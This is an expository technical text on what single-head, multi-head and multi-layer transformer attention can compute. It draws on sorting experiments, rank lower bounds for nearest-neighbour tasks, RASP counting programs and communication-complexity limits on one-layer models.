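Gatmiry and colleagues gave their models a second attention layer that the task doesn't require. Each layer had one head and a feed-forward layer, and the models had no position codes. The models learned to sort 16 different numbers, drawn from 1 to 256 in the main experiment, and all reached perfect accuracy on lists of that length.

The researchers then removed the second attention layer from each trained model. This made no difference in some models, but in others the share of lists sorted correctly dropped to about zero. Hardly any models fell in between. Every model needed the first attention layer. Models that sort without the second layer are called single-stage, and those that need it are called two-stage.

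Only the two-stage models remained almost perfect on longer lists. The single-stage models also failed on short lists of consecutive integers in random order.

Gatmiry and colleagues attribute this to small gaps, which become more common as lists grow. But a single small gap isn't rare even with 16 numbers out of 256. Each gap has a 1 in 16 chance of being 1, so an average list contains about one pair of consecutive numbers. Training lists hardly ever contain several keys just above the query. Three gaps of 1 in a row follow a given number about once in 5,000 cases with 16 numbers, and about once in eight with 128.

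Further training runs support the link. Single-stage models trained on lists of 32 predicted 89% of the next numbers correctly in a list of 32 consecutive integers. If the errors were independent, only about 3% of such lists would be error-free. Two-stage models trained on lists of the same length made no errors. Single-stage models trained on lists of 64, where small gaps are common, also got every number right.

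Every model worked for gaps up to a certain size and failed abruptly beyond it. This limit was lower for models trained on longer lists. It was usually higher for two-stage models than for single-stage models trained on lists of the same length.

The crowding can be seen directly in the attention weights. Gatmiry and colleagues counted the keys that received more than 4% of the weight, and they call these keys the candidate set.

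| List length | Single-stage, first layer | Two-stage, first layer |
|---|---|---|
| Training length | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 8 times training length | 8.7 | 3.1 |

The single-stage figures are about what a fixed slope would produce. If the successor's score is about 0.8 above the next key's at the training length, and scores keep dropping by that amount from key to key, then three or four keys get more than 4% of the attention. In lists eight times as long, the gaps between keys are about an eighth as large, so each drop shrinks to about 0.1 and nine keys get more than 4%. This rough calculation assumes even gaps, but it suggests that the single-stage head applies the same slope on long lists, where the keys are closer together.

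At the training length, the head in a single-stage model usually ranks the successor first. When it doesn't, the network still outputs the right number, presumably because the feed-forward and output layers pick it from the blend of candidates, as the copying pattern does in McDougall's model. That becomes much harder when nine candidates have similar weight.

### An upper bound from the first layer

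The two-stage models sort perfectly, although for gaps of average size their first attention layer gives the most weight to the right key in only about 86% of steps. The second layer does so in about 99.5%.

The first layer's wrong answers can still be useful, because any number in the list that is larger than the query is at least as large as the successor. If the query is 3 and the first layer attends to 6 instead of 5, the second layer can use 6 as an upper bound and needs to rank only the keys from 3 to 6 correctly. Gatmiry and colleagues propose that two-stage models work this way.

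To test the idea, they wrote the second layer's score as

s = q(z, x)·k(t, y),

where z is the current number, t is the number at the key, and x and y are the numbers to which the first layer attended from the query's position and from the key's position. In this simplified form the first layer puts all its weight on one number. The score hardly changed with y but depended strongly on x, with high scores for keys between z and x.

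x changes the direction along which the second head scores the keys. Without position codes, the query vector for 3 in the first layer is the same in every list, so 3 always produces the same order there. In the second layer, the query vector depends on the first layer's output, so the same current number can produce different orders in different lists.

The researchers also forced the first layer to attend to chosen numbers. With a current number of 250 and values up to 512, the second layer's top key usually lay between 250 and the chosen number. It rose with the chosen number but levelled off at about 300. When the first layer split its weight among two to four numbers, the top key followed the smallest of them, which is the tightest bound. The pattern did not hold when the chosen number was very close to the current one.

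These interventions show that the bound influences the second layer's ranking at intermediate gaps. They don't show how much the bound contributes to success on long lists, because most gaps in those lists are small, and at small gaps much of the ranking comes from the first layer. For most two-stage models, removing the second attention layer left predictions across a gap of 1 fully accurate, although these models could no longer sort random lists.

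At larger gaps, the first layer attends more to the separator and to numbers already written, neither of which can be the successor. In two-stage models trained on lists of 32 numbers up to 512, the researchers redirected each layer's attention to a different number and checked whether the model wrote that number. For the first layer, they let the change reach the output only by the route that bypasses the second attention layer. At a gap of 20, redirecting the first layer almost never made the model write the chosen number, while redirecting the second nearly always did. The layers divide the task by the size of the gap, whereas the heads that Urdshals and Urdshals studied divide it by the size of the number.

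### What decides which solution emerges

Small differences in the starting weights can change whether a model becomes two-stage. Gatmiry and colleagues trained 100 models for each setting on lists of 16 numbers up to 128. When both layers started with weights of standard deviation 0.01, 26% of the models became two-stage. All of them did when the second layer's standard deviation was raised to 0.013, and none did when the first layer's was raised to 0.012 instead. The researchers suggest that the layer with larger initial weights gets larger gradients and develops structure first. If the first layer solves the task early, little training signal remains for the second.

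Models were more likely to use the second layer when the task was harder or the model was smaller. Nearly all models were single-stage when there were 64 possible values, and most were two-stage when there were 512. With 256 values, every model with 32-entry token vectors was two-stage, and no model with 80-entry vectors was. The two types were equally likely at around 61 entries.

Rank may contribute to the switch, since a single head's rank can't exceed the width of the token vectors. But even 80 directions are far too few to order 256 values freely, so no threshold in rank explains it. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that wider vectors let the head separate values with smaller weights, which training reaches sooner when the weights start small.

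Another experiment shows that sorting long lists does not require two attention layers. With two heads in each layer and a width of 64, every model was single-stage and handled long lists. Models with one layer and two heads also handled them. Removing one of the two heads from a one-layer model eliminated most of its accuracy, even when either head alone was large enough for the task. The failure on long lists occurs in solutions that rely on one head, and a second head in the same layer can prevent it as well as a second layer can.

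Four-layer models with one head per layer followed the same pattern as the two-layer models. Those that could run on the first attention layer alone failed on long lists, while those that needed at least two attention layers succeeded. The researchers found no clear division by gap size in the four-layer models, so the mechanism they describe may be specific to two layers.

### Finding the minimum and giving change

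Finding the minimum requires only the first step of sorting. The query is always the separator, so one fixed order is enough, as in the models that Gross and colleagues trained to find the largest number. Gatmiry and colleagues trained their two-layer architecture to find the minimum of lists of 16 numbers up to 4,096, now with repeats allowed. Some models again ignored the second attention layer and others needed it, but this time the models that ignored it did better on longer lists.

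Two-stage models get worse when many numbers are close to the minimum, while single-stage models have more trouble with repeated numbers. For example, to outweigh 15 copies of the second-smallest number, the smallest number needs an attention score that is higher than theirs by more than ln 15, or about 2.7.

As lists get longer, their numbers become crowded well before any one number appears many times. The two smallest numbers are about 240 apart on average in a list of 16 and about 16 apart in a list of 256, but even at 256 any particular value appears only once in every 16 lists on average. The two-stage models' weakness with crowding therefore matters at shorter lengths than a weakness with repeated numbers would. It remains unexplained why the second layer makes crowding harder to handle near the minimum but easier to handle in sorting.

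The third task is greedy change-making, which repeats a predecessor query. The model reads a set of coin values and an amount, then writes the remaining amount after each subtraction. With coins of 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9 and an amount of 14, it should write 5 and then 0.

Gatmiry and colleagues trained models on sets of eight coins and tested them on larger sets. As in sorting, models that relied more on the second attention layer tended to do better, but the link was weaker. The effect of removing that layer ranged from none to complete failure. Unlike in sorting, the model must also subtract the coin after finding it. It could use its second layer partly for the subtraction, so the removal test is weaker evidence here of how the model ranks the coins.

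## What extra heads and extra layers add

In the sorting experiments, a second head or a second attention layer often let a model sort long lists that a single head could not. Extra heads give a layer more orderings of the same keys, and an extra layer lets an ordering depend on what an earlier layer computed.

### Heads add their outputs

A layer runs its heads in parallel and adds their outputs. Each head turns its own scores into weights before this addition, so two rank-one heads give two separate orderings rather than a single rank-two ordering.

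If each key's coordinates are its value and its place of arrival, the query (−1, 1) gives higher scores to keys with smaller values and later arrivals. A rank-two head with this query ranks key 3 first. The table shows the same score split between two rank-one heads, one for small values and one for late arrivals.

| Key | Small-value head | Recency head | Average of the two | One rank-two head |
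|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.245 | 0.662 |
| 2 | 0.696 | 0.032 | 0.364 | 0.244 |
| 6 | 0.013 | 0.636 | 0.325 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 0.035 | 0.012 | 0.023 | 0.004 |
| 9 | 0.001 | 0.086 | 0.043 | 0.001 |

The rank-two head adds the two scores inside the exponential, so its weights are proportional to the product of the two rank-one weights. Key 3 ranks second in both rank-one heads, which is enough here to give it the largest product. Adding the weights instead puts keys 2 and 6 above key 3, because each ranks first in one head.

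Separate orderings are still useful, for example when each head handles its own block of values, as in some of the sorters. Layers can also replace heads. Yang and colleagues leave multi-head attention out of their definitions because single-head attention can emulate it. One way to do this is to run the heads in successive layers, each writing its output into its own spare coordinates.

### Replacing one wide head with many narrow ones

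Low-rank heads can be a very poor substitute for one high-rank head. Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna prove this for a nearest-neighbour task in *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (2024) and extend the result in a later version, *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers* (2025).

The query y and the keys are random unit vectors with d entries, and the layer must output the key nearest to the query. Because the keys all have the same length, the nearest one has the largest dot product with the query. A hard-attention head whose W is the identity matrix, which has rank d, therefore gives the right answer for any number of keys. A softmax head can make its average error over random inputs as small as desired by using a large enough multiple of the identity.

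The lower bound already holds for two keys at right angles to each other. Error here means the average squared distance between the output and the right key. Picking the wrong key costs 2, and always answering with the midpoint of the two keys costs 0.5. A layer with H heads of rank r has an error of at least ε in both of these cases, where c, c′, C and C′ are fixed constants:

| Regime | Conditions | Number of heads |
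|---|---|---|
| High accuracy | r ≤ d − 3 and ε ≤ c/(d + 1) | H ≤ C·2^(d − (r + 1)·log₂(2d/r)) |
| High dimension | d ≥ 5 and ε ≥ c′/(d − 2e²r) | H ≤ ½·(d / (2e·(r + C′/ε)))^(C′/ε) |

For vectors of dimension d = 64, the exponent in the high-accuracy bound is 50 at rank 1, 28 at rank 8 and 13 at rank 16. It falls to −2 at rank 32 and stays negative at higher ranks. So this bound requires exponentially many heads only when their rank is below about d/2.

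For a fixed error ε, the high-dimension bound requires the number of heads to grow at least like a power of d/r, and halving ε doubles the exponent. The condition on ε requires d to be more than 2e² (about 14.8) times the rank. The original 2017 transformer, with 512 entries and heads of rank 64, doesn't meet this requirement. A model with 8,192 entries, the width that Amsel and colleagues give for LLaMA, meets it with heads of rank 128.

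Both bounds also hold for scores that are not bilinear. A head may compute its weights in any way from the query and an r-dimensional projection of the keys, and it may multiply its output by any d × d matrix. The bounds therefore cover heads with biases, rotary embeddings or ALiBi.

The task is hard because the right answer depends on every coordinate. Key x₁ is nearer than x₂ when (x₁ − x₂)·y is positive, and this dot product is a sum of d terms. By a rough calculation for d = 64, a head that adds up only 16 of the terms picks the right key 67% of the time, and one that adds up 32 picks it 75% of the time. Two heads that each add up a different 32 terms cover all the coordinates. When both pick the same key, it is the right one, but this happens only about half the time. Otherwise the layer outputs the midpoint, so its average error is about 0.25. Softer weights reduce this error but don't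 eliminate it.

It is still unclear how many narrow heads the task needs. For rank-one heads and large d, Amsel and colleagues show that reaching error ε takes at least on the order of d^(1/(4ε)) heads. They also argue that about d^(2/ε²) random heads are enough. At ε = 0.1, the two exponents are 2.5 and 200.

Both versions contain a second result that is exponential in d − r, so for large d it also covers heads of nearly full rank. In the 2024 version, the task is to find the nearest key after adding a fixed number to each key's squared distance. One full-rank head with a bias can do this, while low-rank heads need exponentially many heads or exponentially large output weights. The low-rank limit holds only if the error, relative to the size of the vectors, must fall like 1/d⁴. The 2025 version removes that condition by using a more artificial task, which adds and subtracts 2d² + 1 biased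 nearest-neighbour answers. For this task, 2d² + 2 full-rank heads reach any accuracy, while low-rank layers need exponentially many heads or exponentially large weights even for an error of 1/40.

All these bounds assume vectors spread evenly in every direction. Amsel and colleagues list text, whose tokens are discrete, as an open case. If the property that matters occupies only a few directions, a narrow head can be enough. For example, numbers encoded as points on a parabola need a head with only two dimensions, however wide the token vectors are.

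### What happens in training

Amsel and colleagues also trained standard transformers on a related task. The input was 16 random points with 64 entries each, and for every point the model had to output the farthest of the others. (The nearest would have been the point itself.)

With one layer, only heads of rank 64 learned the task accurately. Even 128 heads of rank 32 failed, although they had 64 times as many parameters as a single full-rank head. Amsel and colleagues report that in the one-layer models that succeeded, the score matrix was close to the identity multiplied by a negative number with magnitude above 1,000. Training had therefore found the hand-built solution, with a minus sign because the target was the farthest point.

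More layers helped the models with low-rank heads, but the best of these, with five layers of 128 heads, did no better than a full-rank model with one layer and one head. By the paper's formula, the five-layer model had 320 times as many attention parameters as the full-rank model, though the text gives a factor of 80. This comparison excludes some five-layer models that appeared to have trouble training.

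The 2025 version adds a test in which a transformer reads examples of a linear function and predicts its next value. Among models with the same number of parameters, those with fewer, wider heads were more accurate. This suggests that rank matters for tasks other than finding nearest neighbours, though it doesn't show that the ordering of keys is the reason.

### Voting across two layers

Depth can partly make up for low rank. A two-layer construction by Amsel and colleagues takes a majority vote of random rank-one heads to choose between two keys. Each head picks the right key with probability 1/2 plus an amount of order 1/√d, which is about 53% at d = 64 by a rough calculation. With enough heads, the majority is almost always right.

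The construction attaches two extra coordinates to each token as a label, because without them the second layer would receive only a blend of x₁ and x₂ in unknown proportions and couldn't count the votes. The labels in the blend show which key got more votes, and a second-layer head looks up the key with that label. This takes a number of heads proportional to d³/ε², far fewer than the exponential bound for one layer.

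The construction handles only two keys, and Amsel and colleagues expect any extension to N keys to need a model that grows with N. They conjecture that no transformer of fixed size with heads of rank below d can approximate the nearest neighbour for every N, whatever its depth. A counterexample would mean that depth can fully replace rank.

Experiments by Amsel and colleagues fit the conjecture so far. In two-layer models, narrow heads became less accurate as the number of points grew, while full-rank heads stayed accurate. Attaching extra position coordinates greatly improved narrow heads in three-layer models but had no effect in one-layer models, as one would expect from the voting construction.

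### Why one score can't find the median

A different limit applies to any score, whatever its rank or formula, that is computed from the query and one key at a time. With such a score, including the bilinear score, adding a third key never changes which of two keys ranks higher.

Suppose a head has to select the median of three numbers, always with the same query. In the list 1, 2, 3 the median is 2, so 2 must outscore 3. In the list 4, 2, 3 the median is 3, so 3 must outscore 2. No score can satisfy both, and position codes don't help because 2 and 3 have the same positions in both lists.

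These lists also rule out selecting the second largest number, which is the median when there are three. In longer lists, the argument works for every place except the first and the last. Let a be the number in the wanted place and b the next number above it, so a must outscore b. But replacing a number below a with one above b moves b down into the wanted place, so b must also outscore a.

A task has this problem if deleting a losing key can change the correct answer, because with a single score such a deletion never changes the winner. Finding the second largest key has this problem, since deleting 3 from the list 1, 2, 3 changes the answer from 2 to 1. Finding the successor does not, since deleting 9 or 6 from the running example leaves 5 as the successor of 3.

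Any rule that passes the test on every set of keys comes from an ordering, in which a ranks above b if the rule picks a from the pair. The key that the rule picks from any three must also be the one it picks when that key is paired with either of the others, so the pairwise choices can't form a cycle. A head with one direction per value can then reproduce the ordering.

The argument limits what one head can select, but a layer can still compute some of these answers by combining heads. For three numbers, one head can return the mean, another the largest and a third the smallest. The median is then three times the mean, minus the largest and the smallest. For 7, 2 and 5, this gives 14 − 7 − 2 = 5. With more than three numbers, subtracting the largest and smallest from the total leaves the sum of several middle numbers rather than the median.

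### Count first, then look up

Two layers can select the median of a list of any length, because the first layer can record in each key how it compares with the others. The key vectors in the second layer then depend on the whole list, so the scores of 2 and 3 can change from list to list.

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) uses this idea to sort. It introduces RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to those of attention and feed-forward layers. In its sorting program, each token first counts the keys smaller than its own. Output position p, numbered from zero, then looks up the token whose count is p.

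In the list 7, 2, 5, the counts are 2, 0 and 1. The second layer can use the quadratic lookup score 2pc − c², where c is a key's count:

| Output position | Score of 7 | Score of 2 | Score of 5 | Selected key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 |

A query looks up count 1 to get only the median. In a list of n numbers, looking up count n − 2 gives the second largest.

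Attention returns averages, so the program uses a start marker to count, much as the position code 1/i does. Each token spreads its attention evenly over the marker and all smaller keys, so the marker's weight is 1/(count + 1), where the count is the number of smaller keys. For 7, 2 and 5, the weights are 1/3, 1 and 1/2, which a feed-forward layer converts to 2, 0 and 1. Without a start marker, counting takes two heads.

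Duplicates need an extra rule. In the list 5, 2, 5, both 5s have one smaller key, so no key has count 2 and the last output position has no match. The program therefore also counts equal keys at earlier positions. The first 5 then has count 1 and the second has count 2.

RASP specifies the number of layers and heads but not the rank they need. To spread its weight exactly evenly over the keys smaller than the query, the counting head must give them all the same score and give every other key a much lower one. As in the threshold task, this staircase pattern of scores needs a rank about equal to the number of values.

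The program also assumes that no causal mask hides later tokens. With a mask, the 7 at the start of the list could not attend to any smaller numbers and would get a count of 0. A causal model can still find the second largest number in two layers. Its final token attends to the largest number in the first layer and the next largest in the second, which gives 7 and then 5. The two-layer sorters of Gatmiry and colleagues seem to pass an upper bound between layers in a similar way.

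Sorting experiments don't show a clear need for the second layer. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of up to 100 tokens with 100 possible symbols. Average accuracy was 99.8% with two layers and 99.0% with one. The one-layer models attended fairly evenly, which suggests that they counted how often each symbol occurred and that the feed-forward layer did the rest. Counting works because the set of symbols is small and fixed, while the RASP program works for any number of symbols.

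### How large one layer has to be

For some tasks, a single layer is enough only if its size grows with the length of the input. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) compares the model sizes that different tasks require for inputs of length N.

One layer can do index lookup with width and numerical precision proportional to log N, using the almost orthogonal position vectors described earlier. To put three quarters of the attention weight on the right position, the head must multiply the scores by 2 ln(3N), which is about 16 for 1,000 positions and 30 for a million.

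String equality, which requires checking whether the first half of the input is identical to the second, is harder. A two-layer model can do it with two heads per layer and a width proportional to log N. In the first layer, each token in the second half attends to its counterpart in the first half, and a feed-forward layer checks whether they match. The second attention layer averages the results to detect any mismatch.

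A one-layer model that compares two strings of N/2 bits needs a size that grows almost in proportion to N. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove this by imagining two people who each hold part of the input. For every head, each person adds up the exponentials and the weighted values for their own tokens and sends the totals to the other. With width m, H heads and p-bit numbers, they exchange at most 3m(p + log N)H bits. Comparing the strings takes about N/2 bits of communication in the worst case, so m·H must be at least about N/(6(p + log N)).

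This bound matters only for very long inputs. A layer with width 4,096, 32 heads and 16-bit numbers would violate it only when the input exceeds about 32 million tokens. The proof also doesn't extend to two layers, because by the second layer each token's vector already mixes information from both people's parts.

Bhattamishra and colleagues tested models on another task with a similar bound, checking whether two kinds of brackets match when nested at most two deep. One-layer models of width 256 were nearly perfect up to length 100 but much less accurate on longer strings, while two-layer models of width 64 were nearly perfect up to length 400. The bound doesn't rule out far smaller one-layer models at these lengths, so the one-layer models probably failed because the task was hard for them to learn.

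Two layers of logarithmic width can also solve a version of nearest neighbour in which a label follows each vector and the model must output the nearest vector's label. The first layer finds the nearest vector and the position of its label, and the second fetches the label. The vectors must have length one, and the margin may shrink no faster than a fixed inverse power of N. This doesn't conflict with the bounds on narrow heads because, as Amsel and colleagues point out, the heads in this construction act on every direction of the input vectors.

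### Squaring the dot product

Changing the score itself produces other orderings. In *Reorganizing attention-space geometry with expressive attention*, Gros (2024) squares the dot product z of query and key and replaces softmax with weights proportional to z²/(1 + z²). Keys that point along the query or directly against it then rank high, and keys at right angles to it rank last. A key inside the convex hull can now come last. It still can't come first, because the square of an average never exceeds the largest of the squares. The score also still can't pick out the median, because the comparison between two keys doesn't depend on any other key. On one small sequence-prediction task, this version reached perfect accuracy with 52 symbols of context, while ordinary attention needed 56. Gros changed both the score and the weighting, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of squaring.
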